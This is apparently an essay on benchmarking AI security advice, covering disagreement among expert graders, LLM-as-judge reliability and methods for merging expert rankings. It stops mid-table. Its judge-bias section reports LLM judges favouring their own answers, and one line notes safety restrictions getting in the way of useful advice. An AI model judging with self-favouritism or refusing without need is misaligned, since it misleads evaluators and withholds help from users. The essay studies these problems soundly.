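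Even a compromise of five points each would not completely avoid the choice, because the rubric also marks which criteria an answer should meet at the beginning. If the experts mark only the password manager, an answer that opens with two-step login instead loses three points. If they mark both, an answer must mention both in its opening to avoid losing the three points, even when the user has time for only one.

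The order of work also favours the first expert. The second judges whether a complete draft is acceptable, so they may approve priorities they would not have chosen themselves. Similarly, many experts in the 2014 survey gave the password manager the highest rating without having put it in their own top three. HelpBench's experts probably disagreed less than those in the survey because their questions were more specific, but nobody can check this from the published data.

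Chen and colleagues kept more information about disagreement in their simpler test. Two researchers labelled the answers independently and measured their agreement before resolving their differences, reporting a kappa of at least 0.80. Google's repository contains only one set of points for each rubric and one settled set of grades for each answer the experts scored.

With little extra work, the HelpBench team could have had the two experts each assign points to the same list of criteria before discussing them, then published both sets alongside the final one. The experts could still have corrected each other's factual mistakes. Other researchers could then have seen whether a model scored badly because it was wrong or because its answers matched the priorities of the expert who gave way. Having the two experts write separate rubrics from scratch would reveal more, including what each thought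 worth mentioning, but it would nearly double the work of drafting.

Neither record would show what users need. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that non-experts may differ from experts about which tone and structure are helpful, and suggest testing with users how important the delivery criteria are.

### A Google model as judge

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the questions and wrote draft rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer, including its own and those of two other Gemini models.

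Language models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even with yes-or-no criteria that a computer program could check. In the worst cases, judges were far more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics similar to HelpBench's, the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. GPT-5, for example, rated its own answers about four points higher than a panel of judges did.

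Negative criteria and criteria about communication were especially prone to this bias, and HelpBench relies on both. In the vault rubric, negative criteria account for 18 of the 43 points.

The size of any bias in HelpBench is uncertain. Pombal and colleagues did not test Gemini as a judge, but they did test Gemma, a family of smaller Google models. On HealthBench, Gemma judges wrongly passed failed criteria between 3% and 16% more often in their own answers than in those of unrelated models, compared with 54% for GPT-5. Some judges from other companies graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Ansari and colleagues tested two Gemini models among eight judges of medical answers, and all eight favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, in a list of eight, than the other judges did. But these judges ranked answers against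 each other, which Pombal and colleagues found produces more bias than checking answers one criterion at a time.

Favouritism towards Gemini cannot explain why GPT 5.0 came first, since correcting for it would widen GPT's lead. It could easily explain Gemini 3 Flash's tie for second place among the seven families, because a correction of three points would put Gemini behind Claude, Qwen, Grok and GLM. The correlation of 0.96 with the experts makes a large bias on the facts unlikely, but a large bias on delivery is more likely.

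The team could measure the bias with data it already has. The experts graded 450 answers from six models, so around 75 of them should come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the judge scored those answers higher than the experts did, but not the others, the difference would be a direct estimate of the bias. Outsiders cannot easily make this comparison, because the published file, as Google describes it, has no field for the model that wrote each answer. But they can use the public rubrics to grade new answers with judges from several companies. Pombal and colleagues found that such a panel reduces the bias without removing it.

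However, a panel of judges would not recover the experts' disagreements, because every judge would apply the same rubric points. The judges could agree perfectly and still reproduce the preferences of whichever expert prevailed.

### Looking for faults instead of counting points

Researchers can also evaluate advice without scoring it. The closest earlier work, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, is *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, which Vijay Prakash and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. Prakash's team collected 900 questions that ordinary users ask about security, in seven categories, and identified authoritative sources for the answers. The team then read 1,244 answers from three language models, 900 of them from ChatGPT, and built a list of recurring faults as they read.

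The models had broad knowledge of security, but some of their guidance was out of date, and they recommended security products too readily. Some replies had nothing to do with the question. Kim and colleagues add that the models often failed to mention relevant research and that safety restrictions sometimes interfered with useful advice.

Outdated guidance is the easier of these faults to confirm, because an evaluator can check it against a dated official source. Whether an answer recommends too many products depends partly on priorities. The experts surveyed in 2024 were split on antivirus software, so some would consider a recommendation to buy it a fault and others a sensible precaution.

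Listing faults lets experts put off part of this argument. Two readers can agree that an answer recommends a product the user may not need without deciding whether that is worse than leaving out two-step login. With a rubric, they would have to assign points to both faults. But a list of faults does not show which of two models gives better advice overall, and somebody has to read every answer. NYU, which cites the study, argues that an adviser should ask whether a statement is true "for this user" and whether acting on it is safe. Human readers can consider both questions for each answer, including dangers that nobody had anticipated. HelpBench's experts had to anticipate dangers when they wrote the rubric, so an answer might make a harmful suggestion they had not expected and lose no factual points for it.

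## When the graders themselves disagree

HelpBench's researchers discussed their grades until they agreed, so outsiders cannot tell how often two of them initially disagreed. Medicine has better data on disagreement between graders. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. As in HelpBench, the criteria carry points and a language model decides which ones a reply meets. To check the model's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade replies against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, and it published each physician's verdict separately.

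*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, which a physician could mark only as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians grading at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. If every case had exactly two graders, comparing this with their actual rate of disagreement would give a kappa of about 0.36, which is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

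### Strict physicians, vague criteria and everything else

A few harsh physicians or badly worded criteria could in principle cause most of the splits. To test this, Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in verdicts among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician (some are stricter than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are easier to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

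Differences in physicians' strictness hardly affect how often they disagree. Discarding the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion affects whether an answer passes, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split, depending on the method. Criteria that call for a value judgment divided physicians slightly more often than factual ones, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation.

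The remaining 81.8% includes differences between the answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no separate term for the answer being graded. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and that another fails it, the difference between those answers still counts toward the 81.8%.

The split rate allows a rough correction. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement within a case is half the chance that two graders differ, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for around 62% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% from strictness leaves about 60% for disagreements specific to a case. About 22% of the total comes from differences between answers that the physicians agree on.

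Even the 60% has more than one cause. A physician may have a considered view of a case that colleagues do not share, or may have graded it hastily and would grade it differently another day. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell these apart because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists re-examined samples with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An evaluator of security advice could separate the two causes with little extra work by giving each expert some of the same answers to grade again a few weeks later.

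### What two graders cannot reveal

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so nearly every split is a tie. A tie does not show whether one physician holds an eccentric view or the whole profession is divided. The same split rate could arise if 13% of physicians disagreed with the rest on every case, or if physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%.

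| | A 13% minority on every case | Even division on 45% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians split | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Three physicians are not unanimous | 34% | 34% |
| Five physicians vote three to two | 13% | 28% |
| An ideal judge agrees with a random physician | 87% | 77.5% |

With either two or three graders, splits would be equally common in both professions. With five, close votes would be more than twice as common in the divided profession as in the other. An evaluator who cannot afford five experts for every answer could still use five on a random sample.

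The last row of the table shows why disagreement limits the score of even an ideal judge, one that always gives the majority verdict. In the first profession, where each case has a 13% minority, this judge agrees with a randomly chosen physician 87% of the time. In the divided profession, it agrees on all of the unanimous cases but only half of the others, for a total of 55% + 22.5% = 77.5%. Physicians agree with one another 77.5% of the time in both professions, so a judge that also scored 77.5% could still improve in the first but would already match the ideal judge in the second.

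The recorded verdicts also limit how often any judge can agree with the physicians, whatever other physicians would think. A judge can agree with both physicians when they are unanimous, but with only one when they split. They were unanimous 77.5% of the time and split 22.5% of the time, so no judge's average agreement could exceed 77.5% + 22.5% / 2, or about 89%.

### How averaging raises the limit

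An evaluator can raise the limit by comparing the judge with the average of several graders, because their random errors partly cancel. For scores on a scale, the highest correlation that a perfect judge can expect with the average of *k* graders is

√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

where *r* is the reliability of a single grader, an intraclass correlation like the ones described earlier. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives an example from language testing, where 80 people rated the fluency of 140 recordings. The reliability of a single rater was 0.371. A perfect judge could therefore reach a correlation of about 0.61 with one rater, 0.74 with the average of two, 0.86 with five and 0.99 with all 80. A single human rater reached only 0.62 with the average of all 80, so matching a typical human was far from the best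 possible result.

Averaging works well when graders are trying to measure the same thing and make unrelated mistakes. It helps less when they disagree about priorities. Asking a thousand security experts what to do first would show precisely how many favor each option, but would give no better reason to mark the minority's choice wrong.

### When the question leaves something out

HealthBench also offers a clue about what causes the splits. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. *Reducible uncertainty* is doubt that more information would remove, for example when a user describes a rash without mentioning a new medicine. Other questions involve only doubt that remains when the case is fully described, because medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the split rates for 8,526 cases with these labels:

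| Type of question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the chance that graders disagree divided by the chance that they agree. For questions with missing or unclear information, the odds are 28.0 / 72.0, or 0.39, compared with 0.15 for questions without uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, although the margin of error allows for odds up to 25% higher. This is plausible, since physicians can agree that nobody knows which treatment is better, and so agree on whether an answer conveys that uncertainty.

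The labels predict poorly whether physicians will disagree on a particular case, explaining 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Even when a question was missing information, physicians agreed 72% of the time, so agreement is still the best guess.

Reducible uncertainty only weakly predicts whether graders will split on a case, but it can still matter across all cases. Graders split on about 1,640 of the 8,526 cases, and roughly 960 of those splits concern questions with reducible uncertainty. If those questions had the same split rate as questions without uncertainty, there would be about 510 fewer splits, a 31% reduction in the total.

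That estimate is right only if the missing information caused the extra splits, but the criteria may also have been harder to apply to those questions. Across HealthBench, physicians split on 30% of cases about whether an answer asked for the right context and 19% of cases about whether it expressed suitable doubt. The odds ratios appear not to adjust for this difference. A second comparison partly avoids this problem by including only questions that physicians had labelled for whether they gave enough context. The split rate was 35.3% for questions without enough context and 25.8% for questions with enough.

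Test questions about security should supply the facts that experts would otherwise have to imagine. For example, the question "How do I keep my accounts safe?" could include these details: "I have about 80 shopping accounts and use the same password for most of them. My email already has two-step login, nobody else can open my phone, and I have half an hour." Many experts who would tell a stranger to start with two-step login would probably recommend a password manager to this person.

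An evaluator could test this by having the same experts grade answers to both versions. If they agree much more on the longer version, most of their original disagreement was about the user. If they still disagree, it is probably about priorities, and more details won't help much. The test should also keep the short version, because real users leave things out and an adviser needs to notice when they do.

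### Judges that match the experts

Since experts don't agree perfectly with each other, evaluators often ask only that an LLM judge agree with an expert as well as another expert does. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, applied this test to a benchmark of legal and financial questions from the company Scale AI. Two experts and several LLM judges graded AI answers to 101 of the questions, deciding for each criterion whether the answer met it:

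| Grader | Kappa with the experts | Macro F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge cannot do well by passing everything. The two best judges scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, effectively tying with them. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. Akyürek and colleagues also had an independent expert review each rubric, and report 93.9% agreement that the criteria were valid. As in the surveys of security advice, experts broadly agreed that items belonged on a list but agreed much less on a harder question, in this case whether an answer met them.

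The judge and the experts could tie with a kappa of 0.60 and still make different kinds of mistakes. Two experts who occasionally misread an answer will probably misread different ones, so their errors partly cancel over hundreds of answers. If a judge's errors all favour long answers, they add up and can change which adviser ranks first.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)), and even a thousand would provide less than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the team's comparisons, one AI system appeared significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored these shared errors.

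Shared errors also make agreement among judges a weak substitute for agreement with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between two graders:

| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
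| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer invents facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether it meets the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two, the LLM judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well as people agreed with one another. The gap was much smaller for the task's requirements, which graders could check. If the same holds for security advice, an LLM judge should be better at telling whether an answer mentions two-step login than at deciding whether it gives too much advice. This fits HelpBench, where the judge agreed with the experts more on facts than on delivery.

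### Choosing what to compare the judge with

Averaging the experts' verdicts can also make a judge look better than it is. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of three people rather than with one person at a time, the correlation for the task's requirements rose from 0.418 to 0.519. The judges then appeared to beat the 0.474 correlation between two people, but only because an average is easier to match than one person's verdict. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this by comparing each judge with the two experts separately.

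A more generous rule counts a judge as correct when any expert agrees with it. If the experts split on a yes-or-no criterion, this rule counts either answer as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement ranging from 66% to 96% in 13 studies that compared LLM judges with experts. It describes one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

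Low agreement with experts can be misleading too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three people did on how comprehensive an answer was. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two graders, was 0.41 for the LLMs and 0.09 for the people. Each LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average score. But if a single person's reliability was about 0.09, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average would be at most about 0.48, so the LLM judges did poorly, but not as poorly as the raw correlations suggest.

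Some tests check more directly whether a judge could replace a human grader. One removes each human grader in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining graders about as well as that person did. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, set a pass mark of 0.5 on this kind of test. Compared with the expert who had written the reference solutions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 when grading solutions written by people and 0.00 when grading solutions written by language models. A judge that passes on human work may therefore be unsuitable for evaluating AI advisers.

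### When the judges all side with the majority

Average agreement can also hide what happens to a minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners and 26 LLM judges grade the same 15 answers to questions in the style of Thailand's bar exam, using the same official grading rules and model answers. The examiners and the judges agreed closely on ten answers.

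The other five answers were to a question on which some candidates had reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules did not specify how much this omission mattered. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range and three scored between the majority and the strict examiner. The remaining judge came close to the strict examiner's marks, but not consistently.

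Evaluators usually make this worse by choosing the judge that agrees most with the panel, which tends to rule out any judge that shares the minority's reading. The study has too few answers, and only one dissenting examiner, to show how common that reading is among Thai lawyers. But in security, where a minority of experts might put two-step login first, choosing a judge this way could produce one that consistently marks down their advice.

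### Recording every acceptable verdict

All of these comparisons assume that a grader has one verdict to give. Suppose a criterion is "recommends a sensible first step" and an answer recommends automatic updates first. An expert may think that "met" and "not met" are both defensible, depending on how strictly one reads "sensible". If the form allows only one verdict, the expert's choice may reflect how strict they usually are more than what they think of the answer. Researchers call this problem *rating indeterminacy*.

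The alternative is to let graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which produces a *response set*. An invented example shows how this can change which judge looks best. An expert grades 100 answers, of which 50 clearly meet a criterion, 20 clearly fail it and 30 could go either way. When forced to choose, the expert marks all 30 as not met. Judge A happens to have the same habit but makes ten mistakes on the clear answers. Judge B makes none, but is lenient with the other 30:

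| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 70 clear answers | 10 | 0 |
| Verdict on the 30 open answers | Not met | Met |
| Agreement with the expert's forced verdicts | 90% | 70% |
| Verdicts the expert considers acceptable | 90% | 100% |

Judge A ranks above Judge B if the evaluator has only the forced verdicts, even though all of Judge A's mistakes are real and all of Judge B's apparent mistakes are defensible. The evaluator can also ask the judges for response sets. A good judge should then report that both verdicts are acceptable for the 30 open answers and that only one is acceptable for each of the rest.

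In experiments on 11 rating tasks, judges selected by their agreement with forced verdicts performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, on jobs such as deciding which AI outputs to block. However, the existing data contained only one verdict per person, so the results depend on assumptions about how often people would have accepted a second. Response sets may not be needed for every item, since having people rate about 100 items both ways worked almost as well.

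Response sets, in which each expert marks every acceptable first step, would also give a better record of what security experts think. An expert who names the password manager as the best first step might also accept two-step login, and a single choice doesn't show whether they do. But a response set doesn't rank the options marked acceptable, and it is uninformative if the expert accepts all of them.

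It is better to remove the ambiguity beforehand where possible, for example by defining "sensible" or adding a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it. That raises the question of who decides what the criterion should mean.

### Rewriting criteria without asking people

One approach is to leave the decision to language models, by finding the criteria on which LLM judges disagree and having another model clarify them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into separate clauses, identified the ones that divided the judges most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. They gave the model no human grades, using those only to check the result. For comparison, they also had it rewrite the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

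The clearest effect was on a collection of news summaries that experts had already graded:

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the contested clauses made the judges agree more with each other but had no detectable effect on their agreement with the experts. Rewriting other clauses led to slightly better agreement with the experts, but the difference may be due to chance. On HealthBench, the procedure did not detectably change agreement among the judges, perhaps because it altered only five of the 34 criteria. Agreement with physicians fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A third test, on conversations about general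 topics, showed no clear effect.

Han and Kim suggest that the editing model may use an interpretation that the human graders did not share. For example, a security rubric might include the criterion "puts the most important step first". The most important step could be the one that prevents the most harm or the one that answers the user's question. If the editing model uses the first meaning, five judges may apply it consistently even though the experts who wrote the criterion meant the second.

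Some disagreements among judges have a simpler cause, such as a confusingly worded criterion. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does *not* ask follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up of such questions failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. A person reading the explanation would see that the double negative caused the error.

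Disagreement among judges is still useful for finding answers that need human attention. Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict from a case's wording whether physicians would split on it. By contrast, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 93% of texts where language models agreed on a label, but on only 60% of those where the models disagreed. Reviewing only the answers on which judges disagree would miss cases like the Thai exam answers, where the examiners were divided but most judges sided with the majority. An evaluator should therefore also send experts a random sample of answers on which the judges agree.

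Han and Kim recommend using the judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. But the human graders may also disagree about what a user should do first. In that case, the evaluator should record both readings and score the answers under each.

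## Combining experts' conflicting priorities into one score or ranking

An evaluator who records two readings of a rubric gets two scores for every answer. Researchers can publish both, but a company choosing between two AI advisers usually wants one number. To produce it, someone has to merge the experts' priorities into a single ranking or set of points, and the method they choose can change which advice scores highest.

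### Three ways to add up rankings

The simplest method is to count how many experts name each item. In the 2014 survey of security professionals, this method ranked software updates first. Counting requires little effort from the experts, but it doesn't record their views on items they leave out. An expert who would have put updates fourth has the same effect on the count as one who thinks updates are useless.

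The *Borda count*, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, uses each expert's whole ranking. With four items, an expert's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. The item with the most points in total wins.

A statistical model such as *Plackett–Luce* treats the rankings as noisy evidence about how strong each item is. Under this model, an expert picks a first item with a probability equal to that item's share of the total strength, then picks from the remaining items in the same way. If four items have strengths *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the probability that an expert ranks them in that order is

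a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d)

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the experts' actual rankings most likely. The model also works with incomplete rankings, so it suits surveys in which each expert sees only some of the items.

Suppose three experts rank four advice items for the same user. Two of them agree completely. The third has seen many people lose their phone and get locked out of their email, and puts two-step login last:

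| Expert | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-step login | Password manager | Updates | Backups |
| 2 | Two-step login | Password manager | Updates | Backups |
| 3 | Password manager | Updates | Backups | Two-step login |

The methods pick different winners:

| Advice item | First choices | Borda points | Plackett–Luce strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step login | **2** | 6 | 0.23 |
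| Password manager | 1 | **7** | **0.54** |
| Updates | 0 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Backups | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Two of the three experts rank two-step login first, but it loses the Borda count because the third ranks it last. The Plackett–Luce model gives the password manager a 54% chance of being an expert's first choice, although only one of the three chose it. Under this model, an item strong enough to come first twice would rarely come last, so the last place counts heavily against two-step login. That inference is wrong if the third expert had a different kind of user in mind.

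Counting first choices shows where most experts would start, so it suits a user who will do only one thing. The Borda count suits a user who may do several, because it favors items that every expert ranks high. However, the result of counting also depends on how many items each expert is asked to name. If each had named two instead of one, the password manager would have been mentioned three times and two-step login twice.

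The Borda result also depends on which other items are on the list. If backups are removed, two-step login and the password manager tie at four points each. If updates are removed as well, two-step login wins by two points to one. Whoever compiles the list can therefore change the winner by adding items that no expert would put first.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this kind of trouble has no complete cure. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

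- It gives a consistent ranking whatever rankings the experts submit.
- If every expert puts one item above another, so does the group ranking.
- The group's order for any two items depends only on how the experts order those two.
- No single expert dictates the result.

The Borda count fails the condition about pairs, as the effect of removing backups shows. A majority vote on each pair meets that condition but can produce a cycle. For example, one expert might rank the password manager first, two-step login second and updates third. Another might rank two-step login first, updates second and the password manager third, while a third expert ranks updates first, the password manager second and two-step login third. Two of the three experts then prefer the password manager to two-step login, two prefer two-step login to updates, and two prefer updates to the password manager, so no item comes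 first.

Despite the theorem, some methods can still be better than others, and combining experts' priorities can still be useful. The theorem guarantees only that some set of rankings will cause a problem, and a panel whose members mostly agree may never produce such a set. It also applies only to methods that use rankings. If experts estimate how many takeovers each item prevents, an evaluator can avoid the theorem's limits by averaging the estimates, provided that the experts mean the same thing by a takeover and have the same users in mind.

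It can also be reasonable for other items to affect the order of two. When the experts are estimating a fact, where they place updates may be useful evidence about how they judge everything else. But the evaluator still needs to explain why the method suits the intended user, because calling it neutral doesn't justify the ranking. They also need to check whether another reasonable method gives the same winner.

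### A computed ranking of 374 items

Few panels will rank hundreds of items by hand. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)* estimates such a ranking using the ratings that Redmiles and colleagues collected from 41 experts, three for each of 374 advice items.

A table with a row for each expert and a column for each item has 15,334 cells. Three ratings per item fill 1,122 of them. Redmiles explains that experts rated priority only for advice they thought would reduce risk, so only about 945 cells, or 6% of the table, contain a priority rating.

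*Matrix factorisation* fills in the rest. It became popular as a way of predicting which films a customer would like from the few they had rated. In its usual form, a computer gives each expert a short list of numbers (*p*) and each item another (*q*), and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

predicted rating = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

The computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the experts' actual ratings. It can then predict how every expert would rate every item. This helps because averaging only an item's three real ratings would make it look too important if all three experts happened to be lenient.

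The difficulty is the amount of data. Even with a single number per expert and per item, the computer has to estimate 415 numbers from about 945 ratings. Some results near the top of the list are odd (a lower score means a higher priority):

| Rank | Advice item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use unique passwords for different accounts | 1.81 |
| 2 | Update devices | 1.88 |
| 3 | Use anti-malware software | 1.91 |
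| 6 | Encourage others to use strong passwords | 2.17 |
| 13 | Monitor network traffic on your router | 2.41 |
| 15 | Use strong passwords | 2.45 |
| 22 | Use two-step login | 2.62 |
| 26 | Protect devices against power surges | 2.70 |
| 31 | Use a password manager | 2.74 |

The first two items agree with other surveys. But it is hard to believe that experts would put encouraging others to use strong passwords above using them, or would tell ordinary people to monitor their router's traffic before turning on two-step login. "Remember your passwords" ranks ninth, 22 places above using a password manager, which would make remembering them unnecessary.

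Near-duplicate items are a better test, because they should have similar scores. "Protect devices against power surges" ranks 26th, but "protect your computer from power surges" scores 5.16 and ranks 17th from the bottom. "Update devices" scores 1.88, while "install latest OS updates" scores 4.09. Different experts probably rated each version, and Redmiles notes that the survey illustrated each item with a randomly chosen sentence from the web. A clumsy example could have lowered an item's rating.

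At the other end of the list, the advice to create a new email address after a compromise scores 7.01, although the question offered only six answers. If Redmiles and colleagues numbered those answers from one to six, no average of the ratings could exceed six. Predictions can go above the scale when they rest on very few ratings.

Small differences between scores therefore mean little. Two-step login and the password manager are nine places apart, but their scores differ by only 0.12. If one of an item's three raters had changed their rating by one step, a plain average would have changed by 0.33. A change of that size could put two-step login anywhere from about 10th to about 41st. Factorisation may reduce the effect of a single rating, but the published list gives no margins of error to check this.

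The University of Maryland used the same method to compute a list of users' priorities, on which buying devices with security-focused platforms ranks joint first. On the experts' list, that item scores 4.05 and ranks much lower. An evaluator could use either list to separate the extremes, such as unique passwords and filing taxes early, but should not penalise an AI adviser for reversing two adjacent items.

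Estimating missing ratings by computer works better when experts already agree. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites and found that they were generally highly correlated. The researchers then estimated the missing ratings and merged the sets into one. The sets overlapped enough to show that the experts were measuring much the same thing. The Maryland data have three ratings per item, which is too few to show that experts rating priorities are also measuring much the same thing.

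### Asking the experts again: Delphi

No calculation can supply comparisons that the experts never made. The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, has experts make these comparisons in several rounds. Each expert first answers alone and anonymously. An organiser then shows everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can revise their own. The process ends when the answers stop changing much or after a fixed number of rounds.

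Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. It would also avoid a weakness of HelpBench, where the second expert on each rubric started from the first expert's draft. But experts may move towards the middle because they are tired of arguing or don't want to be the only one who disagrees. If the organiser reports only the last round, readers can mistake that shift for real agreement.

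In security, a Delphi panel would first need a precise description of the user, because experts who seem to disagree about priorities may be picturing different situations. *Evaluation of Draft Trees*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, describes this problem among people deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. In informal tests, disagreements about the result often turned out to be disagreements about the scenario. The developers therefore gave every pilot participant the same scenario and information.

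A panel on advice for ordinary users could do the same by describing one person in detail. Its members would rank the same ten items for that person and give a reason for their first choice. The organiser could then show them the outcome evidence on two-step login and the measured set-up time for a password manager. Experts who change their minds after seeing this evidence have learned something, but those who change after seeing only how the others voted may just be conforming. Publishing the first and last rounds side by side, with the reasons, would let readers judge which happened.

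### Giving accurate experts more weight: Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts' judgements that does not require them to agree. It tests them on questions whose answers the organiser knows but they do not, and gives more weight to those who do well.

For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, the truth should therefore fall outside the range about twice. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose an expert's misses fall equally above and below the range, and the other answers fall equally on both sides of the middle estimate:

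| Misses in 20 questions | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.006 |

The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. An overconfident expert with eight misses would have almost no influence, however senior they were.

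Cooke's method requires some ground truth from a source other than the experts to determine whose opinion to use, but test questions are scarce in security. In a 2022 paper listed in *Biblio*, the bibliography of the CPS-VO research network, Peter Mell writes that security often lacks ground truth about how much each element matters, and he proposes using expert opinion to provide it.

Existing trials and company data could supply a few questions, such as what share of employees in the hospital phishing trial clicked on the email about vacation policy. But experts who had read the study would look well calibrated without having better judgment. Unpublished figures would be safer, such as how many accounts protected by text-message codes a large email provider lost last quarter. But the provider would have to share them, and attackers might change their methods before the panel finished.

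The method also combines estimates of quantities, so it can't directly combine opinions about what should come first. The panel would have to estimate how many minutes each item takes and how many takeovers it prevents per 1,000 users. An evaluator could then calculate which items to recommend within a given time limit. This would settle disputes about priorities that come from different beliefs about the facts. But if two experts accept the same figures and one cares more about stolen money while the other cares more about lost photographs, there is no known answer to test them against.

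### When a rubric names no winner

A rubric combines experts' priorities through the points it assigns to each criterion. If it lists criteria without points, or experts cannot agree on the points, whoever grades the answers has to decide what matters most. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose first checking whether the choice of weights affects the result. The rubric supports a verdict only if every permitted weighting favours the same answer. If the weightings favour different answers, a judge can pick a winner only by adding an assumption, and Pan and colleagues call doing this without declaring the assumption *silent value completion*.

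The check requires little arithmetic. For each criterion, let *x* be the first answer's score minus the second's. Let *w* be the criterion's weight, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The first answer's overall lead is the sum of the products *wx*, and the possible leads form the interval

[ lowest Σ wx, highest Σ wx ]

where "lowest" and "highest" refer to all the permitted weightings. The first answer wins if the whole interval is above zero, and the second wins if all of it is below. An interval that contains or touches zero supports neither.

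Take a short security answer with three steps in order of urgency and a complete answer with 12 steps in no particular order:

| Criterion | Short answer | Complete answer | Difference (*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
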